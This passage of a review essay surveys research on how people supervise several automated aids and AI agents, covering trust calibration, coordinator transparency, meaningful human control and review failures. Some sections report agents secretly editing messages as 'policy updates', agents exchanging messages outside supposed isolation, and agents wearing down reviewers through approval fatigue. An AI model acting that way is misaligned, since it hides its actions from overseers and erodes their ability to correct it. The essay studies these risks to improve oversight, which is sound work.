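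A ship's chart display and route planner may agree about its position because both use the same satellite receiver. A depth sounder is a more useful check on them than a third screen connected to that receiver. Displays should therefore show where each system gets its data, so that the officer can tell how many independent sources there are. This may not be enough, because in research cited by Mishra and colleagues, people counted agreement between related sources as independent support even after the researchers had told them not to. Developers who ask one AI agent to check another's work also get a less independent check if both agents run on the same model.

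### How one unreliable aid affects the others

Operators also form opinions of their automated aids over time. They may judge each aid by its own record (component-specific trust) or judge the aids as one unit (system-wide trust), in which case one aid's mistakes reduce their trust in all of them.

*System-Wide versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids* (Keller and Rice, 2010) compared these possibilities in a simulated flight task. The 36 participants monitored two gauges, each with an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. People treated a perfect aid much as they treated an unreliable one beside it, which fits system-wide trust. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions about Dependence on Four Diagnostic Aids* (Rice and Geels, 2010) extended the test to four gauges with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. A poor aid again lowered people's use of perfect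 ones.

Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight gauges and compared aids that gave false alarms with aids that missed faults. False alarms may make an operator hesitate when the next alarm sounds, while missed faults may lead the operator to keep checking the gauges even when no alarm sounds. Geels-Blair and colleagues called the spread of such effects from one aid to the others "contagion".

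System-wide trust can lead operators to trust some aids too little and others too much. Suppose three of an operator's four aids are never wrong and the fourth is right 70% of the time. An operator who judges them as a unit might treat each as about 92.5% reliable, which is too low for three of them and far too high for the fourth. If each aid gives ten warnings an hour and the operator spends 15 seconds checking each warning, checking them all takes ten minutes an hour. Checking only the unreliable aid's warnings would take two and a half minutes. One poor aid can therefore reduce the number of systems a person can supervise, even when the others work perfectly.

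People probably judge aids as a unit partly because it is easier. To judge them separately, the operator must remember which aid made each mistake while doing other work, and this is harder when the aids look and sound alike. Judging them together can also be sensible when they share a sensor or a piece of software, because a failure in one is then a good reason to suspect the other. In the gauge experiments, though, some aids were perfect even when others failed, so distrusting them was a mistake.

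These experiments and the work on AI advice suggest that people can make opposite mistakes about how closely systems are related. They may treat separate aids as a single system when one fails, or treat two parts of one system as independent sources when the parts agree. No experiment described here tested for both mistakes in the same people, but information about which systems share data or software could help with either.

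To make a system's four automated components easier to tell apart, Lopez and colleagues (2022) gave each one its own voice and compared this version with one that used a single voice for all four. When one component became unreliable, people who heard a single voice lost trust in the others too, while people who heard four voices lost trust only in the component that had failed. But the number of voices did not change how much people used the components. Reported trust can therefore match reliability more closely while behaviour stays the same, so an engineer who wants to change how operators work has to measure their behaviour.

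A more direct remedy would be to show each aid's record beside its warnings. This would work best for aids that warn often and whose errors soon become obvious. A short record can mislead, since an aid that is wrong 14% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of giving 20 correct warnings in a row. An operator may need hundreds of warnings to tell a very good aid from a fairly good one, and a pilot may not hear that many collision alerts in a career.

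### Disagreements about facts and disagreements about objectives

Evidence can show, at least in principle, whether two aircraft are on a collision course or whether a gauge is faulty. But someone has to decide whether saving time or fuel matters more on a ship's voyage, because no sensor can settle that.

The two kinds of disagreement can look identical on a display. In the example of the 360-mile voyage, the route planner proposes 18 knots and the engine manager proposes 12. The officer could find out which kind this is by asking both systems to predict the result of the same speed. If both predict a 24-hour voyage at 15 knots, they agree about the facts that matter here and differ only in their objectives. If the engine manager predicts 26 hours because it allows for an opposing current of just over a knot, they also disagree about a fact. The officer can settle the factual question by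 measuring the ship's speed over the seabed, but will still have to choose between time and fuel.

Alerting systems can also conflict because their objectives differ. Suppose one system gives an alert when the probability of a collision reaches 1 in 1,000, and another when it reaches 1 in 100. If both estimate the probability at 1 in 500, only the first gives an alert. The systems are designed to accept different numbers of false alarms to prevent one collision. More accurate sensors would not remove this difference, so designers have to choose the threshold.

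Nearly all the experiments in this section tested disagreements about facts. Pritchett's simulator calculated which aircraft would come dangerously close. The income, reoffending and dating cases had recorded outcomes, the experts had judged the car prices, and each film reviewer's own star rating showed whether the review was positive. The gauge experiments tested whether people could recognise a reliable source of facts. The results are therefore much weaker evidence of how well an officer would choose between the route planner and the engine manager, which have different objectives.

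Methods that help settle disagreements about facts can mislead when the disagreement is about objectives. A majority vote among independent advisers is useful evidence about a fact. But if four of a ship's six subsystems minimise fuel, a vote will favour low speed only because the designers installed more subsystems that save fuel. Knowing how far to trust each system doesn't settle the choice either. The officer could know that the route planner and engine manager are both completely reliable and still not know whether 12 or 18 knots suits the voyage better.

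The closest experiment on objectives concerned personal dilemmas with no correct answer. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the US and UK. Each person then compared three AI advisers on eight dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured but gave reasons based on the opposing value. Another gave reasons based on the person's values but recommended the other option. The third matched the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

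When people chose which adviser to ask, they most often picked the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite option (40% of choices). This preference weakened when they considered giving the advisers new tasks, and the adviser that agreed with them on both the reasons and the option became more popular. People were also less willing to use any adviser when the advisers had more freedom to act. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about which to consult and 38% of choices about which could act for them.

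These were hypothetical choices about personal life, and the questionnaire may not have predicted what each person would really have decided. The results still suggest that people care about an adviser's reasons separately from its recommendation. An operator also needs those reasons for practical purposes. If the engine manager's display shows only "12 knots", the officer can't tell whether that speed accounts for the deadline. Adding "lowest fuel use, no arrival time set" would show that it doesn't.

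## Whether a coordinator leaves the person informed

An officer who deals directly with the engine manager can check its display to see why it proposes 12 knots. With a coordinator, the officer mostly sees what the coordinator passes on. Supporters of coordinators expect this to save effort without reducing the officer's understanding much. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, led by Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes, tested this with RoboLeader, a program that directs a team of robots for one operator.

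### The RoboLeader experiments

RoboLeader's main job is to plan routes. If a street turns out to be blocked, it works as follows:

1. It checks which robots' routes pass through the blocked area.
2. It finds points outside the area where each of those routes can leave and rejoin its original course.
3. It calculates a detour that stays close to the area, so that the robot still covers most of its original route.
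4. It shows the new route to the operator, who can accept or change it.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010), in *RoboLeader*, tested this by having 30 people direct robots through a simulated town. One group had RoboLeader's help, while the other had to notice each problem and change the routes themselves. Everyone did one mission with four robots and another with eight, and each mission included six events that required a new route. Participants also watched the robots' video for ten armed insurgents and ten bombs, which the robots couldn't recognise. Five times in each mission, the screen went blank and participants answered a question testing their situation awareness, such as which areas the robots had searched.

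| Average result | Four robots, no RoboLeader | Four robots, RoboLeader | Eight robots, no RoboLeader | Eight robots, RoboLeader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurgents found, out of ten | 6.7 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Bombs found, out of ten | 8.3 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Score on the awareness questions | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Workload rating | 67 | 61 | 71 | 67 |

Missions took about 13% less time with RoboLeader, but RoboLeader made no statistically significant difference to any of the four measures in the table. Doubling the number of robots made all four significantly worse. A coordinator raises fan-out only if it takes over the work that limits the operator. Even when RoboLeader planned the routes, people still had to watch the video from every robot, so they found fewer targets with eight robots than with four.

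Judging by their awareness scores, RoboLeader's users seem to have known as much as the others about where the robots were and what they had searched. However, with only 30 people, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point. The questions also did not test whether operators understood why RoboLeader had chosen a route, which they would need to know to catch a bad one.

To identify a target, operators had to click on a robot's small video image to enlarge it. Those with RoboLeader did this significantly less often, which Chen and colleagues called complacency. Shorter missions may explain part of the drop, and people who clicked more did not find significantly more targets. Even so, operators who had help with routes also seem to have watched less, although RoboLeader could not do that task for them.

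A second experiment, reported in *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and Qu, 2011), gave RoboLeader more of the task. In it, 28 people used four ground robots to corner a slow truck whose position, supplied by a drone, appeared on a map. When participants set every waypoint by hand, 63% of them caught the truck. When they chose each robot's destination and RoboLeader planned the route, 96% did. When RoboLeader proposed the destinations as well, 86% did. The gap between the last two results is about three people, which is weak evidence about which level of automation is better.

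Participants' workload was about 9% lower with RoboLeader's help than without it, and their awareness did not differ. They also found about the same share of the insurgents in the video either way. RoboLeader scored best on how well the robots blocked the truck's escape routes, but it calculated that score with its own algorithm, so the share of people who caught the truck is better evidence. The truck moved at only about 3 miles per hour, which left operators plenty of time to follow what was happening.

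### When the coordinator fails to report something

RoboLeader's advice was generally sound in these two experiments. *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, by Chen, Barnes and a colleague, tested a version that made errors. The operator again had four robots. RoboLeader was either 60% or 90% reliable, and its errors were either mainly false alarms or mainly misses. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, misses impaired operators' ability to find a safe route more than false alarms did.

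An operator can check a false alarm, but a missed conflict looks the same as no conflict. Suppose a ship's coordinator misses four of the ten conflicts it should report on a voyage. To find them, the officer would have to compare the subsystems' plans directly, which is the work the coordinator was supposed to take over.

The effect on awareness also depends on which task the software takes over. *Effects of automation on situation awareness in controlling robot teams* (Sycara, 2011) reviewed experiments in which people used robots to search for objects. Automating the robots' routes helped people detect objects and mark their positions, although timing data suggested that people became slightly less aware of where the robots were and which way they faced. Automating image collection made people worse at marking positions. This may be because planning routes distracts people from the search,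 while choosing where to point a camera helps them learn what the place looks like. A coordinator might therefore do less harm by sending a speed to both of the ship's subsystems than by deciding which of their readings the officer sees.

### Showing the plan, the reasons and the uncertainty

One remedy is for the coordinator to reveal more about its decisions. Barnes and colleagues describe a model that divides this information into three levels. On a ship, the levels might look like this:

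- Level 1, the plan: "14.4 knots".
- Level 2, the reasoning: "the slowest speed that meets the 25-hour deadline".
- Level 3, the prediction: "arrival on time, using 64% of the fuel needed at 18 knots", perhaps with a statement of how uncertain this is.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with a simulated military base defended by aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. In each of 24 scenarios, a software agent presented two plans and recommended the first. This recommendation was right in about five out of every eight scenarios. Participants saw only the plans in some scenarios, the plans and the reasoning in others, and all three levels in the rest.

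When participants could see the reasoning, with or without the predictions, they accepted fewer wrong recommendations and rejected fewer right ones. The extra information did not increase their workload or slow them down. They trusted the agent more when they saw all three levels.

Mercado and colleagues had included uncertainty information in the third level, so they couldn't tell how much it contributed. A follow-up experiment by Stowers and colleagues separated it from the predictions. Uncertainty information improved decisions, especially when people needed to reject the recommendation, but did not significantly raise trust. The improvement is useful even without more trust, because operators need to catch bad advice whether or not they like the system. In other experiments, with a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad, adding uncertainty information had no clear benefit. Barnes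 and colleagues concluded that researchers still have to work out where it helps and how best to display it.

More information can also make people accept bad advice. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people supervised a convoy of three vehicles while RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of them wrong. In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. Those who saw RoboLeader's reasons accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who did not. When RoboLeader gave a third group its reasons plus further, ambiguous information, complacent behaviour increased again, performance fell, and people's trust matched RoboLeader's reliability less well.

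The researchers had reported a similar pattern a year earlier. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that greater transparency about the reasoning lowered performance and increased automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation. An analysis of eye movements in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) suggests that people who accepted bad advice after seeing no reasoning were probably complacent, but those who saw the most reasoning were more likely to have been overwhelmed. A designer who counts only how often people accept bad advice could mistake overwhelmed people for complacent ones and make the problem worse by adding more explanation.

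The amount of information therefore seems to matter less than whether the operator can tell what it means for the decision. For example, a coordinator might recommend slowing the ship because the engine is hot, then add that the temperature reading is an hour old. The officer doesn't know whether the engine has since cooled or become hotter, and may accept the advice because there is no firm reason to reject it.

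In the second convoy experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route, and RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on complacency. Wright and colleagues suggested that more information about the task may make a confusing explanation less harmful. An officer who can see arrival time and fuel use at every speed may need little explanation from the coordinator, because the officer can use the display to check the recommendation independently. The planning software used in the base-defence research allows a similar check. Operators can't follow its calculations, but they can compare its options by fuel use and time to reach the target.

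Another idea is to let operators choose how much they see. OrchVis, for instance, hides task details until the user asks for them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that greater transparency helped people use automation accurately, but that letting them select the level was no better than fixing it. Operators who don't suspect a conflict also have little reason to ask for the details that would reveal it.

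### Editing a plan with AMBIPOM

An operator can also take part in the planning. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces AMBIPOM, a program in which a person and a language model work on a plan before and during its execution. Four AI agents, which specialise in code, mathematics, web searches and common sense, carry out the tasks.

AMBIPOM draws the plan as a graph. Each box is a task for one agent, and each arrow shows where one task's result is used in another. For example, a plan to calculate the distance between two athletes' birthplaces could have two search tasks that each find a birthplace and pass it to a mathematics task. The user can run any task separately and inspect its record, such as the search terms, the code or the calculation. This lets the user see more of the plan than a list of steps or a final answer would show.

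The user can change the plan in four ways.

| Method | What the user does | What can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global feedback | Writes an instruction about the whole plan | The language model may rewrite any part |
| Targeted feedback | Selects some of the tasks and writes an instruction about them | The model rewrites those tasks but has to keep their connections to the rest |
| Direct editing | Adds, deletes or alters a box or an arrow | Only what the user edits, with no language model involved |
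| Merging and splitting | Combines several tasks into one, or divides one into two or more | The selected tasks, either by hand or with the model's help |

He and colleagues tested AMBIPOM with 13 people at an industrial research laboratory. Each person corrected eight plans, most of which could contain errors, and used the result to answer a question. They had all of AMBIPOM's methods for four of the plans, and a simpler version with only global feedback and direct editing for the other four.

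The simpler version produced slightly better plans than the full version, though the researchers had expected the opposite. The additional methods did save some effort. Merging and splitting took less mental work than making the same changes by hand, and targeted feedback reduced the number of messages needed to improve a plan.

People typically wrote an instruction to change much of the plan, then edited details by hand. They regarded such instructions as easy but risky, like "rolling a dice", because the model might damage parts that were already right. Editing by hand gave them more control but took more work. Ten of the 13 people usually checked the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to fix. Of the 178 messages they wrote to the model, 169 specified a change and the rest mostly described an error.

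Participants examined intermediate results carefully at first, but as they became tired and more confident in the model's help, they accepted results that merely looked plausible. They were experienced users who had described themselves as fairly careful about checking AI output. The finding comes partly from observation of a small group, in sessions that lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, so it doesn't show how quickly checking declines in ordinary work. But it suggests that making a plan visible won't keep a person informed for a whole shift.

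He and colleagues also tested how well language models revise plans, using 1,150 faulty plans they made by damaging 200 correct ones. Targeted feedback left the other tasks untouched, as intended, but the revised plan often failed as a whole. On mathematics problems, plans revised with global feedback gave the right answer 84% of the time. Plans revised with targeted feedback did so 55% of the time if the model saw only the selected tasks and 66% if it could see the whole plan. The gap was widest for some changes to the plan's structure. When a step was missing, global feedback led to the right answer 86% of the time, compared with 13% for targeted feedback without the whole plan. Protecting the rest of a plan from unwanted changes can also prevent necessary ones, as when the officer enters a new speed in only one of the ship's subsystems.

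AMBIPOM's graph would make some omissions on the ship easier to see. If no arrow brings an arrival time into the speed calculation, the officer can see that the deadline is missing. But the arrows can't form a loop, and the ship's subsystems affect each other in both directions. The chosen speed changes the engine's temperature, which may then limit the speed. The graph would have to show this as a series of repeated calculations, or designers would need another kind of diagram. Also, AMBIPOM's agents all work towards one answer, so the study did not test whether a graph helps people choose between objectives.

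### Coordinators that the agents can't see

Some coordinators are hidden from the people who use a system, and even from the agents they direct. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, compared hidden and visible coordination in 365 simulated runs, each with five agents based on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiment did not include human operators, so it provides no direct evidence about what they would notice or understand.

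The agents worked under one of three arrangements. In the first, one agent was the visible leader and sent summaries under its own name. In the second, one agent secretly edited the group's messages, and the others saw the results as automatic policy updates. In the third, all five were equals, with no editing. Fukui also varied whether the agents had extensive ethical instructions.

In about half the runs, the agents discussed an ethical dilemma in which an automated building manager made increasingly coercive demands. Fukui's index of what he called dissociation rose when agents wrote more in a private channel and used more protective language, and fell when they used more sexual language. With extensive ethical instructions, the index was nearly one standard deviation higher under a hidden coordinator than under a visible leader. The hidden coordinators also wrote more in private and less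 in public than the agents they directed.

In the other runs, the agents reviewed a software specification. When Fukui planted three errors in it, every team found at least one, whatever the arrangement. He concluded that testing only what agents produce can miss changes in how they work.

That conclusion is reasonable as a warning, but the experiment supports it less firmly than it appears to from the figures. The main difference in the index came from the ethical discussion, while the equal performance came from a different task, the code review. Finding one error out of three was also too easy a test to distinguish between teams. The leaders differed in their instructions as well as their visibility. A visible leader was told to make final decisions and a hidden one to work behind the scenes, so it is not surprising that the hidden one wrote less in public. The index counts words and messages,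 so it can't establish that an agent has anything like a psychiatric condition.

The study is therefore relevant to an operator only where it concerns the record of what happened. If a coordinator edits a message and labels it a policy update, someone who later reads the agents' conversation can't tell who changed what. Keeping the original message and the coordinator's version side by side would solve this, but it would make the log longer.

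### Faults in agent systems

Reports from software developers show how coordination goes wrong in practice. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed reports from 21 public software projects and identified 944 that concerned several agents working together.

Problems with orchestration and execution were the largest category, at 22.0% of the 944 reports. Its most common type, with 62 reports, was a failure to coordinate agents or hand over a task. Another 40 reports described steps that ran in the wrong order or not at all. In one case, a chain of agents stopped after the first agent. Problems with memory and shared information made up another 14.7%. For example, an agent often couldn't see what the previous one had stored.

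These percentages are shares of reported problems, not failure rates, because nobody counted the successful runs. The researchers also recorded only the first problem in each report, and users may never have noticed some faults. The figures support the narrower conclusion that developers who have problems with several agents often find them in the connections between the agents.

Some of these faults would be hard to detect from a coordinator's summary. In one report, several agents worked in parallel, but the software combined their results incorrectly and lost some contributions from the final record. Each agent could have done its part properly. A user who read only the combined result would have had to know what it should contain to notice that something was missing. Developers also asked for better ways to see which actions agents had taken and which tools and data they had used.

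A complete log of the coordinator's messages might omit some messages between the agents. In August 2026, the research organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had been exchanging messages, so a designer can't assume that all information passes through the person or the coordinator.

### What a summary can hide

A coordinator saves the operator effort partly by leaving out detail, but its summaries may also leave out signs that two subsystems are in conflict.

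Suppose the ship's coordinator holds the speed at 14.4 knots and reports every hour that the ship will arrive on time. At the start of the voyage, the engine manager proposes 12 knots to save fuel. During the morning, a cooling fault develops, and the engine manager lowers its proposal to 10 knots and then to 8. The coordinator keeps choosing 14.4 because the deadline has priority, so its hourly report doesn't change. An officer who could see both subsystems would notice that the gap between the chosen speed and the engine manager's proposal had grown from 2.4 to 6.4 knots.

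Reporting that gap would take only one more number. With six subsystems, the coordinator could show the largest gap, or any that had grown since the last report. This wouldn't work for every conflict, because subsystems with different jobs may not propose values on the same scale. A cargo monitor, for instance, might warn against rolling rather than against any particular speed. The coordinator would then have to describe the warning in words and state the likely consequences of overriding it.

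Occasional checks by the operator are unlikely to reveal the conflicts that a coordinator's decisions conceal. If a coordinator makes 50 decisions during a voyage and two of them conceal a serious conflict, an officer who examines five at random has only about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the two. The officer would do better to examine the decisions that overrode a subsystem most strongly, but can find them only if the coordinator keeps a record of those disagreements.

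## What makes a person's control real

A person can be present, and even have the final say, without being in control. For example, an officer who finds a hidden conflict in the coordinator's record may still be unable to do anything about it, because the ship is already too far behind to arrive on time or because the officer doesn't know which subsystem to change.

The debate about this difference began with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and governments wanted such weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed an account that they hoped would also suit civilian systems such as self-driving cars.

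They rejected two weaker standards: being "in the loop" and influencing the outcome on purpose. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has too little information, and too few options, to control much. Someone may also influence the outcome on purpose without understanding what the machine can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their own standard on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for ordinary actions. On this theory, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia may fail the first condition, and someone acting after brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated an automated system as part of the process through which a person acts, and turned the two conditions into design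 requirements.

### Tracking

The first requirement is tracking, which means that the system has to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. "Reasons" is meant broadly, and later writers use it to cover goals, plans and norms as well as moral principles.

A system can produce good results while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would therefore have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The test is whether the output would change if the relevant fact changed.

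The ship's subsystems can together fail this test even though each responds to a legitimate reason, one to time and the other to fuel. Suppose the ship's speed control takes the midpoint of their two proposals, 15 knots. This seems to work with the 25-hour deadline. The table shows the results for other deadlines.

| Deadline | Slowest speed that meets it | Speed the systems produce | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
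| 20 hours | 18 knots | 15 knots | 4 hours late |
| 25 hours | 14.4 knots | 15 knots | 1 hour early |
| 30 hours | 12 knots | 15 knots | 6 hours early, using 56% more fuel than necessary |

The speed never changes, so it doesn't track the deadline. It responds to both proposals only because a rule gives them equal weight, and the officer never decided that time and fuel deserve equal weight on this voyage. The joint result therefore tracks no reason that the officer would endorse.

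### Tracing

The second requirement is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The idea extends a familiar judgement about drunk drivers, who are responsible for a crash even if they were too drunk to control the car, because they chose to drink. In the same way, a pilot who will rely on a collision avoidance system should check before the flight that it will let them do their duty. The pilot can't check everything, so designers and inspectors share the responsibility, and designers must not make the pilot's check unduly difficult. On the ship, the officer should be able to find out before leaving port whether either subsystem takes account of a deadline.

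The same person has to understand both what a system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this case has both kinds of understanding, even though everyone may be acting in good faith.

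The same gap can exist on the ship. The route planner's designers know it ignores deadlines and expect the officer to allow for this. The officer accepts responsibility for arriving on time but believes the subsystems use the deadline. If different companies supplied the subsystems, each company may understand its own product without anyone having thought about the rule that combines the subsystems.

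Control in this sense doesn't require a person to be nearby or to approve each action. A system can also track the reasons of designers or lawmakers, so a route planner that won't plan a route through a prohibited area could be under meaningful human control even when it prevents the officer from going where they want. Control also doesn't guarantee a good result. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is to blame because they control the weapon.

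### When the reasons don't settle the choice

Tracking is harder to define when good reasons support different actions. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that this is common and that the account cannot deal with it adequately. He uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. If the reasons don't favour either option, it is unclear what a system that tracks reasons should do.

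Kozlovski considers three existing proposals. One would have systems respond only to good reasons, and another would set moral boundaries around the system's task. Both can leave several good reasons in conflict. The third would rank reasons on a scale, so that a car could retake control from a driver who wanted to steer but was failing to slow for an obstruction. He objects that such a scale may need a common unit that doesn't exist. The ship's coordinator had this problem when it needed a figure for how much fuel an hour was worth, because the officer may have no good basis for choosing one.

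Better explanations don't remove the difficulty. If a system recommends giving an organ to patient A and cites A's age, the doctor still doesn't know why age outweighed everything in favour of patient B. Similarly, a display that justifies a speed of 12 knots by its low fuel use doesn't explain why saving fuel should come before saving time.

A defender of the account can reply that tracking doesn't require the machine to make these choices. The system could detect that the reasons don't settle the matter and refer it to a person, which is one of Kozlovski's own suggested solutions. He also describes the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that people can create a new reason to choose one of two such options by committing themselves to it. Once the officer decides that this cargo is worth the extra fuel, there is a definite reason for the subsystems to track.

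The reply is good enough for a voyage with one or two such choices. If these choices are common, a system that keeps referring them to a person may not be very useful, as Kozlovski warns, and an operator with six subsystems could run out of time to answer them.

### What the operator needs

The two conditions say little about an ordinary working day. In practice, an operator needs at least five things, and the cases described earlier show what happens without them:

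- Time to notice a problem, understand it and respond. The crew over Überlingen had about half a minute between the opposing commands and the collision.
- Information about what the systems are doing and why. That crew couldn't see which command the other aircraft had received. Presentation matters as well, since, as *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out, the way a system presents information can bias the operator's decision.
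- Competence to judge what the information means. The Patriot crews had practised set responses more than judgement.
- Authority to change what the systems do. Without it, the operator is in the "double-bind" that Voshell and colleagues described, responsible for the result while the automation decides.
- An action that still works. At Nagoya, the pilots pushed against the autopilot, but the design did not let them override it that way.

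The longer a system takes to respond to an order, the less time a person has to decide on one. Suppose an alarm sounds five minutes before a ship reaches shallow water, and the ship needs four minutes to stop. The officer has only one minute to notice the alarm, understand it and give the order. If two subsystems are involved, working out which one is causing the problem could easily take that minute.

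An operator who lacks any one of the five may be unable to prevent harm. If each were present 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be present only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In real emergencies they probably aren't independent, because an operator with less time also takes in less information and uses their skill less well.

### When people check the work and miss the defect

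People can also have the means to control a system and still not use them well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people each to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Participants could read, test and edit everything the agent wrote. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

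The researchers separated three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. The table covers the 71 hidden-defect tasks with usable results.

| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
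| --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's particular risks | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, which makes 28 in all, or 39%. They did some checking in nearly every task, but in about half they never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. In five tasks they produced it but didn't realise what it meant. One program, for example, ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

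Participants' confidence hardly varied with whether they had fixed the hidden defect. In the first round of tasks, it averaged 4.30 out of 5 when they had and 4.12 when they had not. They rated it 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone on repairs. More skilled programmers also did better. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

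A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is only weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly.

These were short exercises with planted defects, and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Some participants said they checked less because nothing important depended on the result. The overall rate therefore can't predict how many defects professional developers would miss. But confidence was only weakly linked to success, which is a good reason not to rely on an operator's assurance that everything looks fine.

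The experiment studied oversight of one agent's work and did not test whether people notice conflicts between agents. Such conflicts may be harder to find, since they can occur when neither agent's output contains an error. Confirming that the engine manager and the route planner are both within their limits would be like running the supplied example again, and would not reveal the problem. The officer could find it by comparing the expected arrival time with the deadline.

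### How agents can wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, because of how AI agents are designed, people become less likely to oversee them well the longer they do it.

They start with the user's workload. Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while approving actions, judging accuracy and anticipating possible harm. The agent produces plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. It may also send so many permission requests that the user stops paying attention to them (approval fatigue). The user's own skills also fade, as Bainbridge warned would happen with earlier automation.

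Training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent has done well. If a tired user approves a plan without reading it carefully, the approval still counts as a success. Even if nobody intends it, training may then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user less likely to look closely.

Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a possibility and did not run an experiment. Their evidence on attention and skill is stronger, but much of it comes from older kinds of automation, other AI tools or people's own accounts. To the objection that people will adapt as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while following a plan with many steps. This shows that adapting will be harder,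 but not that people will fail to adapt.

They recommend changes both to the software and to the way employers organise the work.

| Remedy | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Judgement before advice | The user records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Limits on the agent's freedom | The agent acts alone within set limits and asks only about decisions that need a person |
| Review in batches | The agent finishes a unit of work, then shows all the related changes together |
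| Questions at important moments | The software asks, for example, what assumption the approval depends on |
| Planted errors | The employer inserts known mistakes to see whether reviewers still catch them |
| Practice and rest | People regularly do the work without AI, take breaks and share long shifts |
| Separate roles | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work or have to meet an output target |

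The first remedy would work well on the ship. An officer who calculates the necessary speed before looking at either proposal will see immediately that neither subsystem proposed it.

Planted errors give direct evidence of whether someone is still checking, but an employer needs a fair number of them, because a reviewer who catches only 55% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching five in a row. With several agents, some of the planted errors should be conflicts between pieces of work that are each correct on their own. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance. They also note early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

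### The case for keeping approval steps

The programming experiment suggests that employers would be mistaken to remove approval steps, even though people approve so much without reading it. All 71 hidden defects had passed the automatic check and would have gone through without a human reviewer. The participants stopped 28, which is a poor rate for a sole safeguard but valuable for an extra one.

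Approval also comes before the action, when a person can still prevent it. This matters most for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. Approval also worked better than a veto in some of the experiments with uncrewed vehicles.

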